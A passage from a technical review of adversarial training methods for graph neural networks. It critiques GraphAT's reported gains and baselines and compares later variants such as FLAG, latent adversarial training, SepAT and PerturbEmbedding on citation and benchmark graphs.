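The abstract of the GraphAT paper gives the improvement over an ordinary GCN as 4.51%. This is an average of relative gains, not a gain in percentage points, and it belongs to GraphVAT. On Citeseer, for example, GraphVAT's 73.7% is 6.35% higher than the GCN's 69.3%. The gains on Cora and NELL are 1.47% and 5.72%, and

$$\frac{6.35+1.47+5.72}{3}=4.51$$

GraphVAT's average gain is 3.0 percentage points. GraphAT, which omits the VAT penalty, gains an average of 2.1 points (3.0% in relative terms). So about a third of GraphVAT's gain depends on adding VAT, and nearly all of that third comes from NELL.

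### The comparison with VAT depends on the baseline

GraphAT scored 1.0 point higher than VAT on Citeseer and 3.2 points higher on Cora. Feng and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial training on graphs should use the links between nodes. Much of the gap on Cora arose because VAT lowered the GCN's accuracy there by 2.1 points.

VAT did not have this effect in other papers. The table compares accuracies from three groups that all used 20 labels per class on the citation graphs. The figures from Sun and colleagues are for the dense version of their method.

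| Source | Cora, GCN | Cora, VAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, VAT | NELL, GCN | NELL, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 81.4 | 79.3 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 81.5 | 82.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | 78.4 | 78.6 | 68.4 | 69.3 | – | – |

VAT lowered accuracy on Cora by 2.1 points in one paper and raised it by 1.3 and 0.2 points in the others. Dropout may explain the difference. The commands that Feng and colleagues published for VAT and GraphAT switch dropout off, whereas Sun and colleagues kept it at 0.5. A GCN may do worse on Cora without dropout, in which case VAT recovered only part of that loss. A result for an ordinary GCN without dropout would settle the question, but Feng and colleagues don't give one.

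The VAT model of Deng and colleagues did slightly better than GraphAT on Cora, 82.8% against 82.5%, and slightly worse on Citeseer, 73.0% against 73.4%. Both differences are smaller than the spread over their ten runs. Even their GCN with random perturbations reached 82.3% on Cora. Their loss also includes a term that rewards confident predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation's target. Still, these results remove most of the accuracy evidence that a node's neighbours are a better target than its own prediction.

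In Sun and colleagues' tests on Cora, dense VAT helped far more when labels were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the papers, about 27, it raised accuracy from 40.6% to 61.8%. With the standard 20 labels per class, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Feng and colleagues tested GraphAT at only one label rate per graph, so it might help far more than they measured when labels are very scarce.

The baselines differ most on NELL, where an ordinary GCN scores 61.2% in Feng and colleagues' paper and 66.0% in Deng and colleagues'. This 4.8-point gap is larger than GraphVAT's 3.5-point gain, and GraphVAT's best result on NELL, 64.7%, is below the higher baseline. Deng and colleagues credit the 66.0% to Kipf and Welling, whose experimental settings Feng and colleagues say they followed. Feng and colleagues also copied the results of four older methods from Kipf and Welling. One of these, Planetoid,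 which learns a vector for each node by predicting the nodes around it, scores 61.9% on NELL, higher than their GCN's score. Neither paper explains the difference between the two GCN scores. Feng and colleagues' GCN was probably undertrained or poorly tuned on this graph, which would have left GraphVAT more room to improve.

### Why GraphAT did less well on NELL

GraphAT scored 1.0 point lower than VAT on NELL, the only graph where it did worse. Feng and colleagues conjecture that NELL's bipartite structure is the cause. Relation nodes have neither words nor a class, so pushing an entity's prediction away from theirs is less useful than pushing a paper's prediction away from those of the papers it cites. They suggest that GraphAT still helped a little because training pulls the predictions for two entities linked to the same relation node towards that node's prediction, and so towards each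 other.

This explanation fits how the method works. One could test it by comparing each entity with entities two edges away instead of with its direct neighbours, but Feng and colleagues did not try this. Their explanation also relies on the 61.2% baseline. If the baseline were 66.0%, GraphAT's 62.3% on NELL would be a loss to explain rather than a small gain.

### Results by number of links

Feng and colleagues also grouped the nodes by number of links: one or two, three to five, and six or more. Only about 10% of the nodes in these graphs have six or more links, and a large share have one or two.

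With nodes grouped by their number of links, GraphVAT beat the ordinary GCN in seven of the nine combinations of graph and group. The exceptions were the best-connected nodes on Cora and on NELL. For nodes with one or two links, GraphVAT was better on every graph, by 5.45% on average. Feng and colleagues concluded that it is more effective in the sparse parts of a graph. If the 5.45% is a relative gain, like the 4.51% for all nodes, it is only about one percentage point larger.

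A GCN already averages over a node's neighbours, but a paper with one citation has little to average over, so a penalty on disagreement between neighbours could plausibly help it more. However, Feng and colleagues ran this analysis on GraphVAT, which adds a VAT term to GraphAT's loss. That term doesn't depend on a node's links, and the extra gain could come from either part of the loss.

Both models were most accurate on nodes with three to five links. Feng and colleagues think that nodes with fewer links get too little information from their neighbours, and that nodes with many links tend to be general entities that are hard to put in one category. A survey article cited across several fields would be an example. They suspect that the ordinary GCN was underfitting on well-connected NELL nodes, where it did 27.7% worse than on the other two groups. More regularisation makes underfitting worse,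 which would explain the failure there. They have no explanation for the exception on Cora. It may be chance, because the group contains only about 100 papers (10% of the 1,000 test papers), so each one changes its accuracy by about a point.

### Accuracy on perturbed features

To measure stability, Feng and colleagues added graph adversarial perturbations of length 0.01 to the features and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. On Citeseer, accuracy fell by 21.1% for the ordinary GCN and 4.1% for GraphAT. On Cora, it fell by 6.6% and 1.6%, respectively. The table shows the corresponding accuracies, assuming the clean results were those in the main comparison.

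| Training | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, perturbed | Cora, clean | Cora, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 69.3 | 54.7 | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 70.4 | 82.5 | 81.2 |

On these figures, GraphAT prevented about four fifths of the accuracy loss on Citeseer and three quarters of it on Cora. It was more accurate on the perturbed Citeseer features than the ordinary GCN was on clean ones. The reduction in accuracy loss is far larger than the gain in clean accuracy and is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs, although Feng and colleagues again don't report that variation.

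The ordinary GCN loses nearly 15 points on Citeseer, a large drop for so small a change. Part of the drop probably occurs because the perturbations are coordinated, so their effects can add up along the edges. Feng and colleagues did not include random perturbations of the same length, which would have shown how much the direction matters.

The test favours GraphAT. It uses the same attack that GraphAT trained on, and its budget of 0.01 matches the published training commands for both graphs. A model can learn to resist perturbations generated one way without resisting others of the same size. The attack also takes only one gradient step. Cao and colleagues set a more demanding standard in their 2025 study of a different form of adversarial training for GCNs, using a multi-step attack and repeating each experiment ten times.

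The attack is designed to make each node's prediction differ from its neighbours' predictions, and any loss of accuracy is a side effect. In the two-node example, the same kind of perturbation corrected a wrong prediction. An attacker who knew the labels could maximise the classification error directly and would probably do more damage with perturbations of the same length. GraphAT's 70.4% accuracy on Citeseer under perturbations of length 0.01 is therefore better read as an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy than as an estimate of it.

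In this test, Feng and colleagues compared GraphAT only with ordinary training. They did not include a GCN trained with VAT, which also learns to keep its predictions steady under small changes to the features. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the stability comes from using the neighbours as the target and how much any adversarial penalty would give.

### Divergence between linked nodes

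GraphAT's regulariser is meant to bring the predictions of linked nodes closer together. Feng and colleagues checked this by averaging the KL divergence between their predictions over linked pairs, using clean features, for the test nodes and for the whole graph.

| Linked pairs | Ordinary GCN | GraphAT | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, test nodes | 0.345 | 0.308 | 11% |
| Cora, whole graph | 0.333 | 0.299 | 10% |
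| Citeseer, test nodes | 0.132 | 0.127 | 4% |
| Citeseer, whole graph | 0.137 | 0.130 | 5% |

The divergence fell in every case, but only slightly. An ordinary GCN already produces fairly smooth predictions because it averages over neighbouring nodes, which limits how much further the penalty can reduce the divergence.

Divergence between neighbours' predictions fell most on Cora, where accuracy rose by 1.1 points, and least on Citeseer, where accuracy rose by 4.1. These results don't fit well with Feng and colleagues' interpretation of smoother predictions as a sign of better generalisation. If smoother predictions were the main cause of the accuracy gains, Cora should have gained more than Citeseer, though two graphs are too few to establish a pattern. The gain on Citeseer may come mostly from something else, such as the flatter response to small feature changes or the extra training signal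 from unlabelled papers.

KL divergence depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether linked nodes get the same class. If two linked papers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the same topic, and training halves the log-odds of both, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.55. The divergence drops from 0.226 to 0.085, although neither paper has changed class. Some of the measured reduction could therefore come from lower confidence. Feng and colleagues do not report the share of linked pairs with the same predicted class, which would separate this effect from increased agreement.

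### Later reruns

No independent rerun of GraphAT's clean accuracy seems to have been published. Other researchers have mostly copied the original numbers. *GraphMix* (2019), which proposes another way to regularise GNNs, lists GraphAT at 82.5% on Cora and 73.4% on Citeseer and marks both figures as taken from the GraphAT paper. Cao and colleagues describe GraphAT but run their main experiments on their own training procedure. In *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey earlier work, including GraphAT, and criticise adversarial training for GNNs as largely confined to particular datasets and model types. This is true of the GraphAT experiments, which used one type of GNN and three graphs.

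The closest thing to a rerun is by Li, Peng and colleagues, in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022). They trained GraphVAT as a baseline for their own defence, tuned its perturbation budget, and averaged over ten runs. They report its accuracy only on graphs whose edges an attacker had changed, not on clean graphs, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2019 table. Under Nettack, GraphVAT classified 10.4% of the targeted Cora papers correctly, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary GCN.

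Feng and colleagues' published commands cover Cora and Citeseer but not NELL, the graph with the most doubtful baseline. The command for GraphVAT on Citeseer sets an early-stopping window of one epoch, while all the others use ten, which may be a typing error.

### Accuracy on these graphs in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy of plain GCNs has hardly changed. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) tests whether reported gains from combining graphs with language models hold when compared with simple baselines. It trained a GCN with ten random seeds on the public split, the fixed choice of labelled and test papers that Kipf and Welling used. Accuracy was 81.9% on Cora (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 70.8% on Citeseer (standard deviation 1.2 points).

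On Cora, GraphAT scores only 0.6 points above this baseline, less than one standard deviation, so a lucky run of an ordinary GCN could match it. On Citeseer it leads by 2.6 points, more than two standard deviations, so that gain is probably real. The original comparison showed a larger Citeseer lead of 4.1 points because Feng and colleagues' GCN scored 1.5 points below the newer one. SGC, a simplified GCN without the non-linear step between layers, narrows the lead further by scoring 71.9% on Citeseer.

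Changes to the network can improve accuracy as much as adversarial training. *How Wide and How Deep?* (2025) describes a way to choose the width and number of layers of a GNN. Applied to a GCN, it raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.7% on Cora and from 70.7% to 72.3% on Citeseer, averaged over ten runs on random splits. The gain on Cora is more than twice GraphAT's, but the gain on Citeseer is smaller and not statistically significant. An earlier benchmark, *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2021), combined several training techniques and reached 85.5% on Cora over 100 runs. Its best result on Citeseer, 73.4%, equals GraphAT's.

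| Source and model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GraphAT (2019) | 82.5 | 73.4 | – |
| *GraphMix*, GCN (2019) | 83.9 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| *Bag of Tricks*, best combination (2021) | 85.5 | 73.4 | 80.8 |
| *How Wide and How Deep?*, GCN with chosen size (2025) | 83.7 | 72.3 | 80.1 |
| *Big Claims, Small Margins*, GCN (2026) | 81.9 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because the choice of split can change accuracy by more than most methods do. *GraphMix* reports that switching from the standard split to ten random ones lowered its method's accuracy on Cora from 83.9% to 82.1% and raised it on Citeseer from 74.7% to 76.5%. Li and colleagues' ordinary GCN scored 86.6% on clean Cora, higher than every method in the table. However, they labelled 10% of the papers, about 250 instead of 140, and kept only the largest connected part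 of the graph.

Reported standard deviations can leave out the variation caused by the choice of data split. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) uses one random split of each citation graph for all five of its runs, and states that its standard deviations on those graphs reflect only the random starting weights. Results on the public split have the same limitation, since running ten seeds on one set of test papers does not measure how accuracy would change on a different set.

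NELL has largely dropped out of use. *How Wide and How Deep?* and *Graph Transductive Sharpening* both test on the citation networks and newer graphs, but not on NELL. There is therefore no recent figure to show whether an ordinary GCN's accuracy on NELL is 61.2% or 66.0%.

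## Variants that perturb something else

The 2019 experiments gave little evidence that a node's neighbours are a better target than its own prediction, and most later methods leave the neighbours out of the objective. These methods still train a GNN against a worst-case change, but the change may be to a hidden layer, the weights or the graph itself, and it is usually chosen to increase the ordinary classification loss.

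Directional graph adversarial training (DGAT), from 2021, keeps the neighbours but gives them a different job. GraphAT pushes a node's prediction away from its neighbours' predictions, while DGAT allows the node's features to move only towards its neighbours' features. According to *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, this restriction is meant to stop perturbations from spreading between neighbours. One way to write such a restriction is

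$$r_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{x_j-x_i}{\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert},\qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0$$

where the attack chooses only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, so a paper with three links has three numbers to choose instead of 1,433.

In the earlier two-node example, moving node $i$ by 0.1 towards its neighbour raises its probability of class 1 from 0.622 to 0.671 and reduces the divergence between the two nodes from 0.219 to 0.152. GraphAT's perturbation of the same length raised the divergence to 0.306. With a linear model and one neighbour, a step towards the neighbour's features can only reduce the divergence, unless it overshoots. This perturbation is closer to blending two linked papers than to making their predictions disagree. It also produces more plausible features, since a blend of two word vectors has no negative entries and no words that both papers lack. DGAT adds a regulariser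 against worst-case perturbations, and its reported advantage is greatest when very few nodes have labels.

### Perturbing the first hidden layer

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, moved the perturbation from the input to $H^{(1)}$, the output of a GCN's first layer. That layer has already mixed each node's features with its neighbours', so a change to $H^{(1)}$ can represent a change to the features or the edges. Because $H^{(1)}$ is continuous, perturbing it also avoids a search over discrete edges.

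Each node's row of $H^{(1)}$ may move by a vector $\zeta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$. The regulariser is the largest resulting change in the GCN's final scores, before the softmax:

$$\mathcal R=\max_{\lVert\zeta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert\hat A(H^{(1)}+\zeta)W^{(1)}-\hat AH^{(1)}W^{(1)}\big\rVert_F^2=\max_{\lVert\zeta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert\hat A\,\zeta\,W^{(1)}\big\rVert_F^2$$

As in VAT, $\mathcal R$ compares a node's scores under perturbation with its own clean scores, so it uses neither labels nor neighbours' predictions. Jin and Zhang search for $\zeta$ with Adam and add $\gamma\mathcal R$ to the supervised loss. Because $\mathcal R$ grows with the square of $\epsilon$, only the product $\gamma\epsilon^2$ matters, so they fix $\gamma$ at 0.1 and tune $\epsilon$.

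$H^{(1)}$ cancels in the second form of the regulariser, so the penalty depends only on the graph and the second-layer weights. In the three-node path, with one hidden number per node, a second-layer weight of 2 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst perturbation shifts all three hidden values by 0.1 in the same direction. Averaging preserves that shift and the weight doubles it, so each score moves by 0.2 and the penalty is $3\times0.2^2=0.12$. With ReLU and no bias terms, doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weight leaves every prediction the same but reduces the penalty to 0.03. The usual penalty on large weights limits this rescaling, but a lower value of the regulariser alone doesn't mean the model is more stable.

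The example also shows how much this method differs from GraphAT. The method's worst perturbation moves all the nodes together, so the gaps between neighbours' scores do not change.

Over 20 random splits, latent adversarial training raised a GCN's accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% on Cora and from 70.9% to 72.1% on Citeseer, and lowered it from 79.0% to 78.8% on Pubmed. The gains on Cora and Citeseer are two to three times the spread across splits, while the loss on Pubmed is well within that spread. On Citeseer, SGC did almost as well with no adversarial training. On an eight-core processor, latent adversarial training lengthened an epoch on Cora from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds.

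Jin and Zhang also ran Nettack against 100 test nodes, with budgets of one to ten changes on Cora. The attack succeeded clearly less often against their model than against an ordinary GCN, whether it could change only edges or both edges and features. The result held on Citeseer and two other citation graphs, with each target's budget equal to its number of links. Nettack computed its changes using a simplified GCN, not the defended model, so these rates measure resistance to an attack designed for another network.

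Perturbing the hidden layer is an imperfect substitute for perturbing the graph. With ReLU, every entry of $H^{(1)}$ is zero or positive, but the perturbation can make entries negative, which no change to the features or edges could do. Deleting an edge also changes the averaging in both layers of a GCN, while a perturbation of $H^{(1)}$ can represent only the change in the first.

### A worst case without a search

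Seven years later, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a formula for a similar shift in the input features. They removed the ReLU, so that a perturbation $\Delta X$ changes the scores of a GCN with $L$ layers by $\hat A^L\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the layers' weight matrices. If the whole perturbation may have total length $\delta$, the one that changes the scores most is

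$$\Delta X^\star=\delta\,\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\,w_1^\top$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $w_1$ is the feature direction that $W$ amplifies most. Every node moves in that direction by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$, so a paper with 99 links moves five times as far as a paper with three.

The training method SepAT recomputes $w_1$ from the current weights at each step, then adds $\Delta X^\star$ to the features and, separately, subtracts it. The penalty is the squared change in the model's output on labelled nodes. Like latent adversarial training, SepAT compares each node with itself.

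| Graph | Clean, GCN | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, GCN | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| Pubmed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

The attack in the table has a budget of $\delta=10$ for the whole graph, or about 0.19 per paper on Cora. If the rows stay binary, as Mafi and colleagues describe them, that is about 4% of the length of a row with 20 words. GraphAT's budget is a similar share of a normalised row, but in the 2019 test its attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora by only five points. Pushing every node in the same direction seems to reduce accuracy far more than pushing each one away from its neighbours.

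Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT only against the attack it was trained on, and they acknowledge that they did not try attacks along other directions. They also considered penalising the size of $W$ directly, but rejected the idea because smaller weights shrink the margins between classes by the same factor as the effect of a perturbation, so changing the predicted class is no harder. The same objection applies to latent adversarial training, whose penalty also depends on the size of the weights.

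### FLAG and the label loss

Kong and colleagues released FLAG (Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs) in 2020 and published it in 2022. Like GraphAT, it perturbs the input features, but it does so to increase the cross-entropy on labelled nodes. It is meant to improve accuracy on clean data.

An ordinary three-step PGD attack runs three backward passes to build a perturbation and a fourth to update the weights. FLAG gets both kinds of gradient from each pass:

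1. It adds uniform random noise to every feature, between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. It computes the label loss and runs one backward pass, which gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. It stores a third of the weight gradient and moves every entry of the perturbation by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has three weight gradients, then updates the weights once with their sum.

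In symbols, with learning rate $\tau$ and $M=3$,

$$\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i-\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),y\big)$$

FLAG is based on "free" adversarial training for images, which updates the weights after every pass, so each new perturbation is applied to weights that have changed since it was calculated. FLAG avoids this mismatch by updating the weights only after the last pass. It also trains on small, medium and large perturbations, whereas PGD trains only on the final one, and Kong and colleagues credit this variety for much of the benefit. With a graph attention network on ogbn-products, a graph of goods that customers buy together, accuracy was 79.45% without perturbations, 80.96% with eight-step PGD, 79.42% with eight-step free training and 81.76% with three-step FLAG.

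FLAG has no separate budget $\epsilon$, so a feature can move by at most $M\alpha$. Unlabelled nodes get a larger $\alpha$ than labelled ones. The reasoning is that a labelled node's prediction depends less on distant nodes than on its own features, so the distant nodes can tolerate a bigger change. The larger $\alpha$ helped more on ogbn-products, where 8% of nodes have labels, than on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph where 54% do.

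FLAG's loss includes only the predictions for labelled nodes, so an unlabelled node affects the loss only by influencing those predictions. If it is outside every labelled node's receptive field, the gradient for its perturbation is zero, and the perturbation stays at its initial random value. GraphAT's regulariser, by contrast, covers every node's prediction.

#### Results on large graphs

The table shows results with and without FLAG, averaged over ten runs. GraphSAGE and DeeperGCN are two other GNNs. The figures for ogbn-proteins, a graph of associations between proteins, are ROC-AUC scores. Random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The figures for the other datasets are percentage accuracies.

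| Network | ogbn-products | ogbn-arxiv | ogbn-proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74 → 72.04 | 72.51 → 71.71 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 → 79.36 | 71.49 → 72.19 | 77.68 → 76.57 |
| Graph attention network | 79.45 → 81.76 | 73.65 → 73.71 | – |
| DeeperGCN | 80.98 → 81.93 | 71.92 → 72.14 | 85.80 → 85.96 |

The 2.3-point gain for the graph attention network is several times the spread between runs. Most of the gains on ogbn-arxiv are a few tenths of a point. FLAG also raised scores on predicting missing links and classifying whole graphs. The largest gain was on a graph of drug interactions, where a GCN's score rose from 37.1 to 51.4, though the spread between runs was about four to five points.

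The two networks whose scores fell on ogbn-proteins, GCN and GraphSAGE, both used the average of the features on each protein's edges as input, because the graph has no node features. DeeperGCN used the sum, and its score hardly changed. When Kong and colleagues gave DeeperGCN the averages instead, even large perturbations had no effect on its result. They conclude that how node features are constructed matters, but it is unclear from the experiments why averages hurt two networks and did not affect the third.

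FLAG was used with dropout throughout. Without either, the graph attention network reached 75.67% on ogbn-products. Dropout added 3.8 points, and FLAG added another 2.3. The gain from dropout makes it look more important that the GraphAT experiments didn't include an ordinary GCN without dropout as a control.

FLAG roughly triples the computation per epoch. When run for fewer epochs, it took 91 minutes on ogbn-products, compared with 88 for ordinary training, and still reached 80.64% accuracy.

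#### The criticism of GraphAT

Kong and colleagues object that GraphAT, batch VAT and latent adversarial training work only for node classification. GraphAT has this limit because its objective compares the predictions for linked nodes, and a model that gives a whole molecule a single label makes no per-node predictions to compare.

The second is that they need at least twice the GPU memory of ordinary training, because they compute a clean loss and an adversarial loss together. GraphAT's penalty can change both the perturbed node's prediction and its neighbour's, so the backward pass needs the intermediate values stored from both forward passes. Holding the neighbours' predictions fixed would remove this need, since the two losses could then be computed one after the other, but it would change the method.

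In tests by Yang and colleagues, FLAG ran out of memory on Penn94, a friendship graph of 41,554 students, while a baseline labelled VAT did not.

#### Do discrete features explain the gains?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs, but FLAG raised it on most graphs. Kong and colleagues conjecture that this difference comes from the data rather than the network. Node features are often discrete, such as whether a word is present, whereas pixel values are nearly continuous.

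FLAG also raised the accuracy of fully connected networks, which ignore the edges, from 61.06% to 62.41% on ogbn-products and from 55.50% to 56.02% on ogbn-arxiv. Adversarial training can improve accuracy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On Cora, one-step perturbations helped a GCN with the original features but hurt it once the features contained enough added Gaussian noise.

The first observation supports only half of the conjecture. It shows that the gain doesn't require message passing, but both graphs have continuous features. The Open Graph Benchmark uses principal component analysis to compress the word counts in ogbn-products to 100 numbers, and represents each ogbn-arxiv paper by an average of word embeddings. The Cora experiment changes two things at once, because Gaussian noise makes the features continuous and also obscures the information in them. Kong and colleagues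 note that they have no theory for the effect.

### Perturbing the graph's spectrum or the weights

*Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) perturbs the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix rather than individual edges. It approximates the matrix by its $r$ largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, $\hat A\approx U\Lambda U^\top$, then takes one gradient step on $U$ and another on $\Lambda$ to raise the label loss. Each perturbed version adds a cross-entropy term to the training loss, and neither the perturbations nor these terms compare neighbours' predictions.

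With $r=30$ on a 2,485-paper version of Cora, $U$ has about 75,000 entries, compared with 6.2 million in the adjacency matrix. But the perturbed matrix doesn't correspond to a real graph, because it has small fractional links, some of them negative, between papers that don't cite each other.

Li and colleagues, who developed the method, report better robustness on four citation graphs with no loss of clean accuracy. The low-rank approximation is itself a defence, because attacks such as Nettack mainly affect the small eigenvalues that it discards. Li and colleagues therefore include a baseline that uses the approximation without adversarial training. They argue that feature-based methods such as GraphAT do not prepare a model for changed edges, because they perturb only features. GraphAT uses the edges to choose its perturbation but does not alter them.

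Adversarial weight perturbation perturbs the model's weights instead of the data. It looks for the small change that most increases the training loss, then updates the model to reduce the loss at those changed weights. This favours flat minima, around which the loss stays low and which tend to generalise better. The same weight change applies to every node, so this method avoids the overlapping perturbations that *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* tries to separate.

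Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that the image version fails on GCNs when the budget is large. They set the budget for each layer to $\rho$ times the size of its weights. On an easy two-class problem with 200 nodes, accuracy was 97% at $\rho=0.5$ but 51%, no better than guessing, at $\rho=2.5$. They explain that perturbing every layer makes the final scores so large that the softmax saturates and its gradient vanishes. Their version leaves the last layer or layers unperturbed and mixes in the ordinary loss:

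$$\lambda L(\theta+\hat\delta)+(1-\lambda)L(\theta)$$

Wu and colleagues report consistent gains across tasks and models. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on a GCN, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Cora but fell by 0.6 on Citeseer and 1.1 on Pubmed.

### PerturbEmbedding

In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed PerturbEmbedding, which adds a perturbation to the output of each hidden layer:

$$H^{(l)}\leftarrow H^{(l)}+\Delta_H$$

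One version of the method adds bounded random noise. The other trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations that increase the label loss. Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the GNN. The generator replaces the gradient calculation that other methods repeat at every step. Neither version uses neighbours' predictions.

The experiments with GCNs and graph attention networks perturb only the first layer's output, as latent adversarial training does. Only LINKX, a network that processes features and edges separately before combining them, is perturbed in every hidden layer.

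#### Are the other perturbations special cases?

Yang and colleagues argue that perturbing features, edges or weights is a special case of perturbing embeddings. For one layer without its non-linear step, the algebra is

$$A(X+\Delta_X)W=AXW+A\Delta_XW$$
$$(A+\Delta_A)XW=AXW+\Delta_AXW$$
$$AX(W+\Delta_W)=AXW+AX\Delta_W$$

The last term in each line is a change to the embedding. The non-linear step isn't a serious obstacle to this, because $\Delta_H$ can be defined as the difference that remains after that step. This shows only that every earlier perturbation has some effect on the embedding. Adversarial training also depends on which perturbations the budget allows, and the sets of allowed perturbations differ.

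In the three-node path, suppose an embedding perturbation raises node 1's average score by 0.1 and leaves the other averages unchanged. Getting the same result from the raw scores requires raising node 2 by 0.2, lowering node 3 by 0.2 and leaving node 1 unchanged. If both perturbations are limited to 0.1 per node, the embedding perturbation is allowed but the equivalent feature perturbation is not.

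Most changes to the first hidden layer's embeddings can't be produced by changing the first-layer weights, because there are fewer weights than embedding values. On Cora, a GCN with 16 hidden units has 22,928 first-layer weights and 43,328 values in its first hidden layer. For example, two papers with identical averaged features have the same first-layer embedding whatever the weights are, but perturbing the embeddings directly can make them differ.

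Edges are the clearest exception, because deleting one changes the averaging in every layer. Reproducing that change takes a perturbation in every layer, which the GCN experiments did not use. The three equations also describe only where a perturbation enters, not what it is meant to increase. GraphAT's distinctive feature is its objective, which PerturbEmbedding doesn't include.

#### What it gained

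The table gives percentage accuracy for a GCN, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the best result from any random or adversarial perturbation of features, edges or weights. Chameleon and Squirrel are graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, and Film links actors who appear on the same page. Most edges in these three graphs join nodes of different classes.

| Graph | No perturbation | Random embedding | Adversarial embedding | Best other |
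|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.28 | 88.13 | 87.81 | 88.09 |
| Citeseer | 76.68 | 78.02 | 78.63 | 78.49 |
| Pubmed | 87.38 | 87.99 | 87.90 | 88.35 |
| Penn94 | 82.10 | 82.98 | 82.72 | 82.80 |
| Chameleon | 64.56 | 67.85 | 68.51 | 68.16 |
| Squirrel | 50.72 | 51.12 | 56.52 | 53.68 |
| Film | 29.14 | 30.25 | 29.38 | 30.66 |

PerturbEmbedding improved on the plain GCN on every dataset, but so did the alternatives. Its only large lead over the best of them is 2.8 points on Squirrel. It leads by 0.04 points on Cora and 0.14 on Citeseer, far less than the spread between runs, and trails on Pubmed and Film.

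PerturbEmbedding is the most accurate strategy in 34 of the 42 combinations of three networks, seven graphs and two kinds of perturbation that Yang and colleagues test, but in only 8 of the 14 that use GCNs. Yang and colleagues attribute its lead to the other methods being special cases of it, but that would predict an advantage for GCNs too. When they compare it with earlier adversarial methods, they report the better of its random and adversarial results on each graph, which favours it. Their VAT baseline is still more accurate on Cora, at 88.37%.

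Random noise beat the trained generator in 11 of 21 comparisons. This near tie fits the earlier finding by Miyato and colleagues that adversarial directions help less when labels are plentiful, since about half of the nodes or more had labels here. It also raises the question of whether random noise would do as well as FLAG, which Kong and colleagues compared with other adversarial methods but not with random noise alone.

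### Attacking agreement between neighbours again

Attacks on neighbour agreement are also used in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The network takes two altered versions of a graph, called views, and learns to give each node similar embeddings in both while keeping the embeddings of different nodes apart. A simple classifier then predicts labels from the embeddings. *Edge Self-Adversarial Augmentation Enhances Graph Contrastive Learning Against Neighborhood Inconsistency* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents EDA-GCL, a contrastive method that attacks neighbour agreement.

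A separate generator network creates the views by reweighting edges. For linked nodes $u$ and $v$ with generator embeddings $z_u$ and $z_v$, it joins the embeddings in both orders and maximises the squared distance between the results:

$$\big\lVert[z_u;z_v]-[z_v;z_u]\big\rVert^2=2\,\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the graph Laplacian penalty from older smoothing methods, except that the generator increases it. A small network then turns the joined embeddings of each edge's two nodes into two weights, one for each direction. One view keeps the edge with the larger of its two weights, and the other view drops the edge.

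Chen and colleagues' attack resembles GraphAT's, but it measures disagreement in the generator's embeddings rather than in the predictions of the model being trained. GraphAT then trains linked nodes to agree, whereas Chen and colleagues train a node's embedding to stay the same whichever of its neighbours are present, which is safer when many neighbours belong to other classes.

With labels for 10% of the nodes, EDA-GCL reached 85.6% accuracy on Cora, 75.7% on Citeseer and 86.5% on Pubmed. GRACE, a contrastive method that removes edges and features at random, scored 84.1%, 74.4% and 85.5%. EDA-GCL was also the most accurate method compared on four of five graphs where most edges join different classes.

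Chen and colleagues tested versions without the rule that assigns each edge to one view and without the term that limits the difference between edge weights. Removing the rule lowered the score on Cora by 1.9 points. They did not remove the term that pushes neighbours apart, so the gains may come from splitting the edges between two views rather than from attacking agreement.

The table lists these methods alongside GraphAT. Gains are in percentage points over the same network or method without the perturbation, and they come from different data splits.

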